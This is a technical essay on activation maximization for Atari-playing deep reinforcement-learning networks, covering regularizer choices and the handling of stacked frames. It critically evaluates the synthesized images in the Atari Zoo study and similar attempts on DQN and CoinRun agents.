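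With γ = 1, the Sobolev filter leaves a uniform brightening unchanged and reduces a checkerboard to one ninth of its strength. The Gaussian that treats broad patterns in the same way removes the checkerboard almost entirely, so the Sobolev filter preserves more fine detail. If the gradient would brighten a single pixel, the Sobolev filter keeps 25 percent of that change at the pixel, against 8 percent with the Gaussian. On the "king crab" class of VGG19, with 160 steps and a jitter of 2 pixels, Baust and colleagues got crisper images with the Sobolev filter. For Atari, this should help with balls and bullets, though it also lets more pixel-level noise through.

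The Fourier parameterization in Lucid builds smoothing into the representation of the image. The search adjusts the coefficients z of waves of different frequencies, and Lucid multiplies each coefficient by a factor s(f), which falls roughly as 1/f, before summing the waves into pixels. Plain gradient ascent applies this factor twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once in the conversion to pixels. So for the same pixel gradient, the finest stripes across an 84-pixel frame (42 cycles) grow 42² = 1,764 times more slowly than the broadest (one cycle). With Adam, the optimizer in the Lucid notebook, the ratio is closer to 42, because Adam gives every coefficient steps of about the same size.

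The scaling factor s(f) is essential. Without it, plain gradient ascent on the Fourier coefficients changes the pixels exactly as ascent on the pixels would, up to a constant in the step size, because a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing high-frequency noise, but their printed algorithm omits s(f), so any smoothing in their images must come from something else, such as the algorithm's random shifts, scalings and rotations.

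With proper scaling, the Fourier form can also speed up the search. In the Lucid tutorial, searching over pixels reaches an objective of 809 for another GoogLeNet channel, while searching over scaled Fourier coefficients with adjusted colour channels reaches 1,191. The colour adjustment has no use on gray Atari frames. The scaling assumes that an image has strong low frequencies and weak high ones, as photographs do. A one-pixel ball contains all frequencies equally, so it first appears as a wide blob and sharpens only if the search runs long enough.

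The 2023 work on magnitude constraints goes further and fixes the strength of every wave at its value in natural images, so the search can only shift the waves. This leaves fewer regularizer weights to set. An Atari version could take the strengths from recorded frames, but every synthesized input would then have the same overall amount of fine detail, whether the unit responds to a ball or to the sky.

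### The recipe for Atari networks

Such and colleagues started from four 84 by 84 frames of random noise and ran the search in Lucid on DQN and Rainbow networks. For most images, they used jitter as the only regularizer. For some, they added total variation to smooth the image and L1 to reduce noncontributing pixels to zero. Their written description does not give the penalty weights or the number of steps. According to the caption for the third-layer images from Seaquest, they tuned the regularization by hand to improve the picture.

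Leaving out rotation and rescaling made sense for a fixed screen, and using so few regularizers also seems reasonable for a shallow network. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximization to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and got clear pictures from its early layers before adding most of their regularizers. They attribute the noise in deeper layers to gradients that pass through many convolutional blocks. Depth can't be the whole explanation, however, because the robot networks have only two convolutional layers, and Dai and colleagues still could not remove all the high-frequency patterns from their images with blur, scaling and jitter.

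Researchers still use much the same tools. *SALVE* (2025) combines L2 and total variation with random transformations. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) searches over frequency-scaled Fourier coefficients for 2,048 steps, adding random transformations and pixel noise that fades during the search. For their deeper layer, Szokalski and Modrzejewski settled on a jitter of 1, a rotation of 5 degrees and a scale of 1.1, the same values as in the Lucid notebook. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses an existing library's default rotations, scalings and crops. Defaults aren't adjusted to make a particular result look better, but those made for photographs would suit Atari screens poorly.

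### Tuning by eye

Some tuning is unavoidable because the best settings differ between networks. Baust and colleagues measured this on a related task, reconstructing photographs from a network's internal activity and checking whether a second network could still classify them. The second network correctly classified 44 percent of the reconstructions from VGG19 made with total variation, and 14 percent of those made with the Sobolev filter smoothing both image and gradient. For DenseNet121, the Sobolev filter did better, at 10 percent compared with 6 percent for total variation. Results on ImageNet classifiers therefore cannot determine the best regularizer weights for a DQN.

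Tuning the regularizers can also reveal structure that a feature really responds to. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a feature whose image looked like a muddy crowd until stronger random transformations turned it into cables. The dataset examples for the same feature also contained cable-like structures, which is convincing evidence because the examples did not depend on the regularizer settings.

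An image is weaker evidence when researchers choose the search settings only by how the image looks. An essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, observes that researchers in this field don't register their procedures in advance. They adjust objectives and parameters until the images look right, so human judgement acts as a second optimizer on top of gradient ascent. If a meaningless search had a 5 percent chance of producing something that looks like a submarine, the chance of at least one submarine in 20 independent settings would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reader who sees only the chosen image can't tell how many others there were. Real settings give related images, so the true chance would be lower, but the person choosing also knows what the game looks like, which could raise it.

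The regularizers add to the problem on Atari. Total variation favours compact, flat shapes, and L1 favours bright marks on black. Together they produce an image resembling an Atari sprite on an empty screen, even if the unit responds to something quite different. A recognizable object in such an image is good evidence of what the unit responds to only if the object's shape or arrangement is more specific than the penalties alone would produce.

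Hand-tuning also affects comparisons between networks. The Seaquest images show a DQN beside a Rainbow network, and the caption doesn't specify whether both used the same regularizer weights. If the weights were tuned separately, one network's clearer image could reflect luckier or more patient tuning. Such and colleagues limited one kind of selection by showing the first few units of a layer instead of the most attractive ones. Szokalski and Modrzejewski selected more heavily. After an early round of tuning, they restricted later comparisons to the channels with the most promising starting images, and they changed a setting only when the result looked better to them. They disclose this and note that no accepted measure of interpretability exists.

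A stricter procedure would take little compute on networks this small. A researcher could tune the regularizer weights on a few units, fix them, and then publish the images for all the remaining units, including the bad ones. It is also worth running the same random start on unrelated units. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like structure in a starting image for one channel, then found it on other channels with the same random seed.

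## Handling a stack of four frames

The input to an Atari network has four channels, each holding a frame from a different moment. A colour photograph has three channels, for the red, green and blue values of a single moment. Convolution treats both kinds of channel the same way, but software built for photographs makes several assumptions that hold only for colours.

In the settings that Such and colleagues list for their IMPALA agents, the stacked frames are four emulator frames apart, because each action lasts for four emulator frames and the network receives one image per action. At the console's 60 frames per second, the stack covers about a fifth of a second. An object that moves one pixel per emulator frame moves four pixels between stacked frames, so a small object doesn't overlap its previous position.

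### Four moments in place of three colours

In photographs, the red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together. Lucid uses this by searching over uncorrelated coordinates, which a matrix then mixes into colours. A forum question, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, points out that this matrix is hard-coded, so it can't adapt to a network's own input. Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, also assumes three channels and adjusts for colour correlation by default.

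Replacing this matrix with one computed from game frames would make motion harder to produce. Suppose every pixel has the same variance in all four frames, and any two frames have a correlation of 0.95. The covariance matrix then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85 for a change shared by all frames, and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for a difference between frames. Plain gradient ascent on the uncorrelated coordinates multiplies the pixel gradient by the covariance matrix, so for gradients of equal strength, the shared image grows 77 times faster than any difference. The correlation is high because most of the screen stays still, and the search would suppress the few pixels that move. It is safer not to mix the frames.

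The pixel range needs checking too. Lucent keeps pixels between 0 and 1, but some DQN programs take whole numbers from 0 to 255 and divide by 255 inside the network. If the search gives such a network values between 0 and 1, the brightest white reaches the first layer at 0.4 percent of its proper brightness. The resulting image shows how the network responds to an almost black screen.

Displaying the result can also introduce errors. Many image viewers treat a fourth channel as transparency, so if the newest frame comes last, it would set the transparency of the other three. Showing three of the frames as red, green and blue makes still objects gray and gives moving ones colored copies, but it leaves out the fourth frame. Showing each frame in its own gray panel is clearer. Uber's blog post *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019) shows first-layer filters this way, with the oldest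 frame on the left.

The panels should share one brightness scale, because stretching each to its own darkest and brightest values would make a faint frame look as strong as the others. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues used one scale for the whole sequence and presented the motion as a video when they applied activation maximization to networks that recognize actions in video, in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (2018). Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal synthesized eight-frame inputs for a driving agent in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), but printed only the first frame of each, so a reader can't see what moves.

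Such and colleagues released the notebooks that generate their images, but their paper does not specify whether the search adjusted pixels or Fourier coefficients, what range the pixels had, or how the figures were scaled for display.

### One filter, three scenes

Even with the right software, the best input can leave open what kind of change a unit detects. Take a first-layer filter with only two nonzero weights, both at the same pixel p: −1 in the oldest frame, $x_1$, and +1 in the newest, $x_4$. It computes

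$$z = x_4(p) - x_1(p).$$

With pixels between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1, and any stack in which p was black and is now white reaches it. The other 28,222 numbers in the stack make no difference. Three scenes on a black screen meet this condition:

- A white dot, one pixel in size, moves one pixel per frame and arrives at p in the newest frame.
- A white dot appears at p in the newest frame, as a blinking object would.
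- The whole screen turns white in the newest frame.

| Scene | z | Total variation | L1 | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving dot | 1 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Blinking dot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Flash | 1 | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |

The last column adds up how much each pixel changes from one frame to the next. The moving dot scores 6 because, at each of the three steps, one pixel goes dark and another lights up.

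The filter responds equally to these scenes, so the regularizers determine which one the search produces. Total variation favours the flash, L1 and a penalty on change between frames favour the blinking dot, and none of them favours motion. With no penalty, the search changes only the two pixels that affect the filter's response, which also looks like a blink against leftover noise. A synthesized blink is therefore weak evidence that the filter detects blinking objects. This ambiguity is a practical problem in Seaquest, which has both moving and blinking objects.

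Real filters have 256 weights and can be more specific. A filter might respond to a dot that was on the left in the oldest frame and is on the right in the newest. It would respond equally if one object disappeared on the left while another appeared on the right, so it doesn't specifically detect motion. Units in later layers can be more selective. For example, a unit with a positive weight on the difference filter at one position and negative weights at the neighbouring positions would respond to a dot but not to a flash. Comparing the unit's responses to all three scenes would reveal this, whereas the optimum alone might not.

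### Free, equal, smoothed or newest only

Such and colleagues optimized all four frames freely, so the image can show a response to any kind of change, including motion, blinking or something the researcher didn't expect. But nothing makes the frames follow one another as they would in a game. An object can change shape or jump across the screen between frames, and the search will keep the change if it raises the activation.

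Forcing the four frames to be equal reduces the search from 28,224 numbers to 7,056. The resulting stack is like those the network receives when nothing on the screen moves, and it shows which still pattern excites the unit. But the difference filter then computes $y(p) - y(p) = 0$ for every picture y, so its gradient is zero and the search shows nothing. For a unit that responds to both appearance and motion, the search would show only the appearance that most excites it. Comparing the activations from searches with and without this constraint gives a rough measure of how much change between frames adds to the unit's activation.

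A softer way to tie the frames together is to write each one as the sum of a shared image and an image specific to that frame. In plain gradient ascent with equal step sizes, a change common to all four frames then grows five times faster than a difference between them. Motion can still appear if it raises the unit's activation enough.

A penalty on change between frames offers more control. Feichtenhofer and colleagues used

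$$R = \sum \big[\kappa\big((\nabla_x x)^2 + (\nabla_y x)^2\big) + \chi\,(\nabla_t x)^2\big],$$

where κ sets the cost of differences between neighbouring pixels, χ sets the cost of differences over time, and the sum runs over all pixels, frames and channels. In a network trained to recognize actions, they studied a unit that could help to identify billiards. With change over time penalized, the optimized input contained round objects moving in straight lines. With χ = 0, the same unit produced an exploding, accelerating pattern. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the unit accepts a range of speeds and accelerations. A researcher who had tried only one setting would have seen only one kind of motion.

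Their result does not carry over directly to Atari, because the motion input of their network was optical flow, an estimate of the velocity at each pixel. Steady motion produces steady flow, which incurs little penalty. An Atari network receives brightness, and a moving object changes the brightness wherever it goes, so the same penalty discourages motion itself. A dot that moves steadily without overlapping its previous position incurs a larger penalty than one that appears once.

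The remaining option is to optimize only the newest frame and take the three older ones from recorded play. The image then shows what would excite the unit most, given that past. If p was black in the oldest recorded frame, the search for the difference filter adds a white dot, but if p was white, z can't rise above 0. The result can change from one recording to the next, and it doesn't show which past would excite the unit most. Using black frames as the past would remove the need for a recording, but every object would then seem to have just appeared.

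These choices matter because the DQN combines the frames in its first layer, and the later layers have no separate time dimension. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (2021) describes frame stacking as the most common way to give such agents information about time, and proposes an alternative called Flare. Flare encodes each frame separately and passes the differences between the encodings to the rest of the agent. A researcher could maximize one of these differences and know that the target depends on change between frames, but would still not know whether that change was motion or blinking.

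### Shifting the frames together

Jittering each frame separately would also break up real motion. With shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, two frames would get the same shift in only 1 of 25 rounds on average.

Separate and shared shifts give the same average response for a plain weighted sum, but not for a unit that needs a combination of events. Suppose a unit responds only if one pixel is white in the oldest frame and the pixel next to it is white in the newest. If a stack has only those two white pixels, both land in the right place in 1 of 25 rounds with shared shifts, but in only 1 of 625 with separate shifts. Precise motion would therefore add much less to the average response that the search maximizes if the shifts were separate.

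Researchers who train agents on randomly altered images also need to alter every frame in a stack the same way. *CURL* (2020), a method for learning from game images, crops every frame at the same coordinates to preserve the stack's structure in time. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) notes that PyTorch's standard image tools, made for single frames, don't apply the same random change across a stack. In activation maximization, the simplest solution is to store the stack as one image with four channels, since an ordinary shift moves all the channels together. Such and colleagues describe their jitter as a random offset of "the input image", which suggests that they shifted the four frames together in this way.

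### Older frames have smaller weights

The network may also respond much less to older frames. Such and colleagues measured this in a sample of games, with three training runs per algorithm, by dividing the average absolute first-layer weight for each frame by the average for the newest. In networks trained by gradient methods (DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C), the weights were smaller for past frames than for the newest. The filters often had a similar pattern in every frame, with lower intensity in past frames.

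Networks trained by evolution did not show this preference. Such and colleagues suggest that gradients from reward depend more on what is on the screen now. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two evolutionary methods also used it. Another possibility is that random mutations alter the weights for all four frames equally, whether or not each frame is useful.

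Small weights do not prove that an agent ignores the past, but a study of behaviour supports the connection. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, trained DQN agents on 49 games and recorded 10,000 plays of each. They estimated how much an older frame reveals about the agent's action when the newer frames are already known. For the frame just before the newest, this is the conditional mutual information

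$$M_1 = I(A_t;\, Z_{t-1} \mid X_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the action, $X_t$ the newest frame, and $Z_{t-1}$ the previous frame with its action and reward. If the newest frame alone determines the action, $M_1$ is zero. Dann and colleagues counted an estimate as significant only if it was at least as high as 95 of 100 estimates made with randomly redrawn actions.

Such and colleagues compared this with a much simpler measure. For DQN networks on 55 games, they divided the average weight size for the three past frames by that for the newest frame, and ranked the games by this ratio. Of the games in both studies, three of the top four and six of the top twelve were among the eight that Dann and colleagues had found to use memory. A random ranking would put about two of those eight in the top twelve if all 49 games overlapped.

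The agreement is more convincing because the two groups used different trained networks. Still, two of the eight memory games fell outside the top twelve, and the measures can disagree for good reasons. If the newest frame already makes an object's earlier position predictable, the older frame adds no information about the action, even if the network uses that frame. The effects of large weights on older frames can also cancel out in later layers.

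### How faint an older frame can be

The smaller weights affect the synthesized input, but how visibly depends on the limits placed on the pixels. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on one pixel in the newest frame and 0.4 on the same pixel in the oldest, with no other weights. The best brightness for each is:

| Limit on the pixels | Newest frame | Oldest frame |
|---|---|---|
| Range from 0 to 1 only | 1 | 1 |
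| Fixed length of 1 for the whole stack | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| L2 penalty with a weight of 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L1 penalty with a weight of 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the input has a fixed L2 norm or an L2 penalty, the oldest frame is fainter in proportion to its weight. This may look like an object gradually appearing, although the filter only responds less to the object's past position. An L1 penalty, which Such and colleagues added for some images, makes the oldest frame blank even though it still affects the unit. If the only constraint is a limited pixel range, the object's pixels become fully white in both the oldest and newest frames, so the image doesn't show the difference in weight.

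The search can also stop before it reaches these values. Plain gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so stopping early leaves older frames fainter even when the pixel range is the only constraint. Adam largely removes this effect when the search adjusts pixels directly, because it takes equal-sized steps.

The weight measurements are averages over many filters, so individual filters can differ from them. For example, a filter that subtracts the oldest frame from the newest needs weights of similar size on both to cancel out a still background. Its synthesized input should therefore show both frames with similar contrast, even if most filters in the network give more weight to the newest frame.

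## What the synthesized inputs showed, layer by layer

Such and colleagues made their images as a demonstration. Their main product was the Atari Zoo, a collection of trained agents that other researchers can study without having to train them again. They posted the paper in December 2018 and presented it at the IJCAI conference in 2019.

The collection covers seven algorithms and 55 games, with at least three training runs for each combination. The algorithms are A2C, IMPALA, DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and two evolutionary methods, ES and GA, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score. For the networks they trained themselves, Such and colleagues saved copies at fixed times and frame counts, and when an agent reached a human-level score. The DQN and Rainbow networks came from *Dopamine*, and only in their final state. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) had released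 five runs of each Dopamine agent on 60 games.

The synthesized inputs come from a small part of this collection. The paper shows 30 of them, for 15 DQN units and 15 Rainbow units in three games, with one "representative" run for each network.

| Layer and game | Units per network | What Such and colleagues saw | Reported check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional, Seaquest | 3 | Edge-like patterns in both networks | Filter weights |
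| Third convolutional, Seaquest | 4 | Object-like shapes and blinking in both | Real frames, for two Rainbow units |
| Third convolutional, Pong | 4 | Vertical lines and ball-like spots in both | None |
| Fully connected, Freeway | 3 | Lanes, in one Rainbow unit | None |
| Output, Seaquest | 1 | Submarine and seabed for Rainbow, nothing readable for DQN | None |

The software works with the other agents too, and Uber's blog post adds one image from an Ape-X network.

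### How the patch finder works

The check against real frames uses the patch finder, which sorts recorded frames by a channel's largest activation. It traces that activation's position in the channel's map back to the patch of screen that feeds into the unit, and marks the patch with a red square. The correct position of the square depends on whether the network pads its input. The 2015 network doesn't, so a third-layer unit in column k, counting from 0, receives pixels 8k to 8k + 35. But a Rainbow variant on the code-hosting site GitVerse uses the default padding in TensorFlow's Slim library, which adds zeros around the border. Its third-layer map is therefore 11 units wide instead of 7, and the unit in column k receives pixels 8k − 14 to 8k + 21.

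If the Dopamine checkpoints use this padding default, a patch finder that ignored it would draw the square 14 pixels too far right and down. An object in the middle of the true window would sit in the corner of the square. Such and colleagues say their tool accounts for the size and stride of the layers, but they don't mention padding.

The patch finder can only return situations that occurred in the recording. The Atari Zoo stores 2,500 steps of play for each network, which is less than three minutes of game time at four emulator frames per step. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the top few patches may all come from the same moment. Since the tool lists only the strongest responses, a unit that also responds almost as strongly to something quite different would look more selective than it is.

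### The submarine unit

The best-supported unit in the study responds to submarines and is in the third layer of an Ape-X agent. Such and colleagues found it with activation videos, which show the game alongside the frame stack and the activity of every layer. In one channel's map, a bright spot followed the player's submarine. The patch finder then returned six frames, each with the submarine inside the red square.

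A third-layer window covers about 18 percent of the frame. If the square were placed at random and the frames were independent, it would contain the submarine in all six frames only about once in 26,000 tries. The frames probably weren't independent, but the video shows the same match between square and submarine over a longer stretch of play. The six frames don't show whether the unit also responds, more weakly, to enemy submarines.

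Uber's blog post adds a synthesized input for this unit, which fills the screen with blobs that resemble the player's submarine. The repetition suggests that the search maximized the whole channel, not a single unit. When the researchers fed the image back into the network, the channel was highly active across its whole map. This confirms that the search succeeded, but an image from any successful search for this target would produce the same result, whatever it looked like.

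Uber presents the video, the patches and the synthesized image as three kinds of anecdotal evidence that are convincing together. The conclusion seems right, although the image probably contributes least. Anyone who has watched the video already expects a submarine, and it is hard to know what someone who hadn't would see in the blobs.

Such and colleagues found no comparable unit in the networks trained by ES or GA, where activity seemed more spread out across units. Images for single units in those networks would probably be harder to interpret, but the study doesn't include any.

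### Edges in the first layer

In Seaquest, the synthesized inputs for the first three units of the first layer look like edge detectors for both DQN and Rainbow. Such and colleagues report that the synthesized inputs match the layer's filters, which already show the pattern each unit responds to. The first-layer images are therefore best understood as a test of the software, showing that gradients reach the pixels and that the frames are displayed sensibly. This test could still miss a wrong pixel range, because a linear filter responds best to the same pattern at any brightness.

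The edges are less crisp than in networks trained on photographs, and Such and colleagues suggest that Atari screens may be too simple to produce sharper ones. The structure seems to depend on successful training, since the DQN and A2C filters looked more random in Venture, a game these algorithms often failed to learn.

The patch finder gave more specific results here than the synthesized inputs did. One first-layer filter in a Rainbow agent responded most to blinking objects. Its top patches showed the submarine, which can blink before its oxygen runs out, and the oxygen meter, which blinks when it is low. Describing the filter as detecting a change in brightness that often accompanies low oxygen in this game is safer than calling it an oxygen detector, as the caption does. A first-layer unit receives only 8 by 8 pixels from each frame, far too few to follow the length of the meter.

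The same agent has the filter that always responds most strongly at one place on the screen. The filter may be responding to edges that the game draws. If the network pads its input with zeros, the filter may instead be responding to the artificial edge that the padding creates wherever the border of the frame isn't black.

### Shapes and blinking in the third layer

In both networks' third-layer images from Seaquest, Such and colleagues saw particular styles of object, combinations of objects, and changes between frames such as blinking. They had tuned the regularizers by hand.

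Two of the eight units, both from Rainbow, are discussed in detail. The synthesized input for the first contains objects that blink between frames. This alone is weak evidence that the unit detects blinking, but the patch finder showed that, in real frames, the unit responded most intensely when the submarine was blinking and about to explode for lack of oxygen. The agreement makes the interpretation much more credible.

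The image for Rainbow's third unit was unclear. According to the patch finder, this unit responded most when the submarine was nearing the top border of the water. A convolutional unit can't detect the submarine's height directly, so it presumably responds to something that appears in its window when the submarine is near the surface, such as the submarine together with the waterline. A synthesized input could contain both and still look like a blob beside a stripe to anyone who had not seen the patches.

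Both situations matter in the game. According to the *Seaquest* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the emulator's standard interface, the submarine blows up if it doesn't surface before its oxygen runs out, and it earns bonus points for any oxygen left when it surfaces. It would make sense for a trained network to have units for low oxygen and for surfacing, but two units out of 64 channels are too few to show that the layer mostly represents these situations.

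In both cases, the real frames were needed to interpret the synthesized image. Without the patch finder, a reader would know that Rainbow's first unit responds to some kind of blinking, but would know almost nothing about its third. The other six Seaquest images have no reported check, so terms like "object" and "combination of objects" describe how the images look more than what the units do.

The Pong images are harder to assess. Both networks produced vertical lines and small spots that could correspond to the game's paddles and ball. But jitter and the whole-channel objective both favour stripes, so some lines might appear in any game.

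A Pong paddle is about 16 pixels tall on the original screen, or 6 after shrinking, so a line that runs the length of a 36-pixel window is too long to be a paddle. Such and colleagues call the Pong images evocative and say they need further work.

### Lanes, a seabed and an unreadable Q-value

For Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road full of cars, Such and colleagues show the images synthesized for the first three units of each network's fully connected layer. One Rainbow image appears to capture the lanes. They do not interpret the other five.

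Such a unit could plausibly represent lanes, since they always lie in the same place. This also makes the interpretation easy to test. If the stripes show lanes, their spacing and height should match the road, which there is no reason to expect if they come from jitter or overlapping windows.

The networks differ most at the output. The image for Rainbow's first output seems to show the submarine's location and the seabed, while maximizing or minimizing DQN's Q-values produced no readable image. However, the two outputs represent different quantities, since DQN's is a Q-value and Rainbow's is the lowest return atom, at −10.

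Such and colleagues read the Rainbow image as a low-reward scenario, which fits the output's label. But the Farama Foundation's rules for Seaquest list no way to lose points, so a return of −10 can't occur. Whether the image shows a situation in which the network predicts little reward therefore depends on how training treats an atom whose value never occurs.

### How training treats the lowest atom

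Rainbow learns by comparing its predicted distribution with a target distribution. To build the target, it takes the distribution predicted for a later moment, shifts each atom by the reward received in between, and discounts it. The shifted atoms usually fall between the fixed ones, so the method divides the probability of each between its two nearest neighbours. Intel Labs' *Rainbow*, the documentation for its own version of the algorithm, gives the rule for one step. With Dopamine's default of three steps, the target for atom i is

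$$m_i = \sum_{j=0}^{50} \Big[1 - \frac{|\,[R + \gamma^3 z_j]_{-10}^{10} - z_i|}{0.4}\Big]_0^1 \, p_j.$$

Here R is the discounted reward over the three steps, γ = 0.99 is the discount factor, and $p_j$ is the probability that a periodically updated copy of the network assigns to atom j three steps later. The brackets with limits replace any value outside those limits with the nearest one.

Since γ³ is about 0.97, the lowest atom moves from −10 to −9.70 if the agent scores nothing. That is 0.30 from −10 and 0.10 from the next atom, at −9.6, so about a quarter of its probability stays at −10. The next atom moves from −9.6 to −9.31, which is too far from −10 to add any probability there.

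| Next three steps | Where the atom at −10 moves | Share of its probability left at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| No points, game continues | −9.70 | 26% |
| Points, game continues | −8.72 or higher | 0 |
| Game over | The reward received, 0 or more | 0 |

Training therefore affects the lowest atom, at −10, only by lowering its probability. An untrained network gives each of the 51 atoms a probability of about 2 percent. If the network matched its targets exactly each time the copy was updated, the probability at −10 would fall below one in ten million after ten updates. The settings that Castro and colleagues list update the copy every 8,000 agent steps, or about 6,250 times in a full training run.

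The push also fades once the atom's target and predicted probability are both close to zero, because gradient descent changes the logit for each training example in proportion to their difference, $m_0 - p_0$. The hidden units that feed into the logit keep changing, so it can still vary widely between inputs without corresponding to any outcome in the game.

One weak argument supports the low-reward interpretation. Early in training, the target keeps 26 percent of the atom's probability when no points follow and none of it when points do follow. Training therefore pushes the probability down somewhat less in unrewarding situations, and the final weights might preserve a trace of this difference. The argument is weak because the push is at full strength just before the game ends, which is the clearest low-reward situation.

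So the code and the rules support the label but not the interpretation of the image. The output represents a low return, but that return never occurs in training, and training soon stops adjusting the output. The interpretation could be tested directly by running the network on the synthesized input and comparing its Q-values with those for ordinary frames. If they are unusually low, the interpretation holds for this image. A better target for a new search is the atom at 0, the 26th output, because a return of 0 does occur in Seaquest and training can raise or lower this atom's probability.

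The submarine and seabed in the image may still reflect something the network learned. Every output draws on the same 512 hidden units, so even an output with almost no meaning of its own can produce recognizable parts of the game. The most readable output image in the study may therefore come from an output that means very little, while the image for DQN's Q-value, which the agent uses to choose actions, was unreadable.

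### What the comparison of DQN and Rainbow can support

The images above the third layer invite the conclusion that Rainbow learns more interpretable features than DQN. Even if this were true in general, it wouldn't be clear which part of Rainbow was responsible. Castro and colleagues implemented a simplified Rainbow without three of the original's components (double DQN, dueling streams and noisy networks), but it still differs from their DQN in several ways. Their C51 agent lies between the two:

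| Setting | DQN | C51 | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | One Q-value per action | 51 atoms per action | 51 atoms per action |
| Steps of reward in the target | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Choice of past experience | Uniform | Uniform | Prioritized |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 |

According to Google's notes on the Dopamine baselines, the agents share most settings, but their step sizes and optimizers were "taken as published". Any of these differences could affect the images. Castro and colleagues also released C51 checkpoints, so a researcher could make images for all three agents in the same way. If C51's images resembled Rainbow's, the three-step targets and prioritized experience replay would be unlikely causes, but the optimizer would still be a possible one.

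Skill is another possible explanation. Rainbow usually plays better than DQN, and a better player may have clearer features whatever algorithm trained it. Such and colleagues point out that agents can't be compared at equal performance from final models alone, which are all that Dopamine provided. The agents they trained themselves would allow that comparison. For instance, a researcher could compare the Ape-X and A2C networks saved at a human-level score in games where both reached it.

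The sample is also small. None of the three DQN units in Freeway gave a readable image, but even if 63 percent of the layer's units were readable, three randomly chosen units would all be unreadable about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Above the third layer, Such and colleagues single out two images as interpretable, the lanes and the seabed, and both come from Rainbow. That would happen one time in four if each image were equally likely to come from either network.

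Showing more units from the same networks would only partly help in comparing the algorithms, because all the units in a network share one training run, with the same random starting weights and experience. The comparison needs several runs of each algorithm. The study shows one run per algorithm in each game and doesn't explain what made that run representative.

Dopamine's five runs per agent would allow a much stronger test. Raters could score images for a random sample of units from each run, all synthesized with the same regularizers, without knowing which network each image came from. If the algorithms did not differ, the chance that all five Rainbow runs would score above all five DQN runs would be 1 in 252.

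## Why the images were often noise or clouds of colour

Such and colleagues got some readable images among many unclear ones. Two other groups tried activation maximization on game-playing networks, with more regularizers or more changes to the method, and got almost no readable images. One group studied a DQN trained on Atari games, and the other studied a network that plays CoinRun, a non-Atari platform game.

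### Fooling examples from a DQN

Rupprecht and colleagues tried the Sobolev method, which filters each update to suppress fine noise, but it failed. Misuse is an unlikely reason, because Rupprecht had helped to develop the method. They also tried total variation, Gaussian blur, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, and the images were just as bad. The search ended in fooling examples, inputs that strongly excite a unit or output but look like nothing in the network's training data.

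A search that gets stuck also returns noise, but for a different reason. If the network's output is low on the noisy image, the search failed to find a good input. If the output is higher than on any recorded frame, the search succeeded, and the network responds more strongly to noise than to the game. Looking at the image doesn't show which happened, but running the network on it does. Rupprecht and colleagues mention both problems when they describe searches that start from random noise, but they don't give output values for the images in their comparison.

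Rupprecht and colleagues set a demanding standard, since they wanted the search to rebuild a typical game frame, and only targets in the fully connected layer or above depend on the whole screen. They describe the failed images as maximizing "the class", which suggests that they maximized the network's outputs. If so, their result agrees with Such and colleagues' finding that images for DQN's Q-values were unreadable. The more readable DQN images in the Atari Zoo came from convolutional layers.

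Rupprecht and colleagues also trained their agents for less time, two million steps compared with about 50 million for the Dopamine networks in the Atari Zoo. Their Seaquest agent usually died because it ran out of oxygen. Activation maximization may reveal less in a network that has learned less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Atari Zoo's DQN was trained for longer and its Q-value images were no better.

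### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

A CoinRun level contains walls, platforms, saws, enemies and, at the end, a coin that gives the only reward. The game builds each level at random from these parts, which is called procedural generation. A 2020 study compared the synthesized inputs of a CoinRun network with those of GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier from *Feature Visualization*.

The CoinRun network receives a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The game paints the player's speed into the top left corner, so the network doesn't need earlier frames to judge motion. Frame stacking can't explain its poor images, because it doesn't use a frame stack. Weak play can't explain them either, since the network trained for about two billion steps and failed only about one level in 200.

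For each layer they tested, the CoinRun researchers maximized a unit at the centre of each of the first three channels. The first layers of the CoinRun network and GoogLeNet gave comparable pictures, but this is weak evidence that the method works on the CoinRun network, because the best input for a first-layer unit is simply its filter. In the third of the CoinRun network's five convolutional layers, the search produced only featureless clouds of colour, although the same method worked well on a middle layer of GoogLeNet.

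The researchers then changed the search, the target and the network's training:

| Change | Why it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Larger or smaller jitter | A better balance between noise and blur |
| L2 penalty on the first layer's activations | Fewer pixels with extreme colours |
| Matching the activations of a real reference image | Often an easier target than a single unit |
| Maximizing combinations of channels | The network may spread a feature over several channels |
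| Retraining with randomly generated sprites | More varied objects to recognize |
| Retraining with noise in the images | Less reliance on exact pixel values |
| Brief adversarial training | Less sensitivity to small, harmful changes |

None of these changes noticeably improved the pictures. The penalty shrank the area of extreme colour, but what remained was no easier to recognize. The researchers considered rotation and scaling less suitable because CoinRun's screens don't rotate or change scale.

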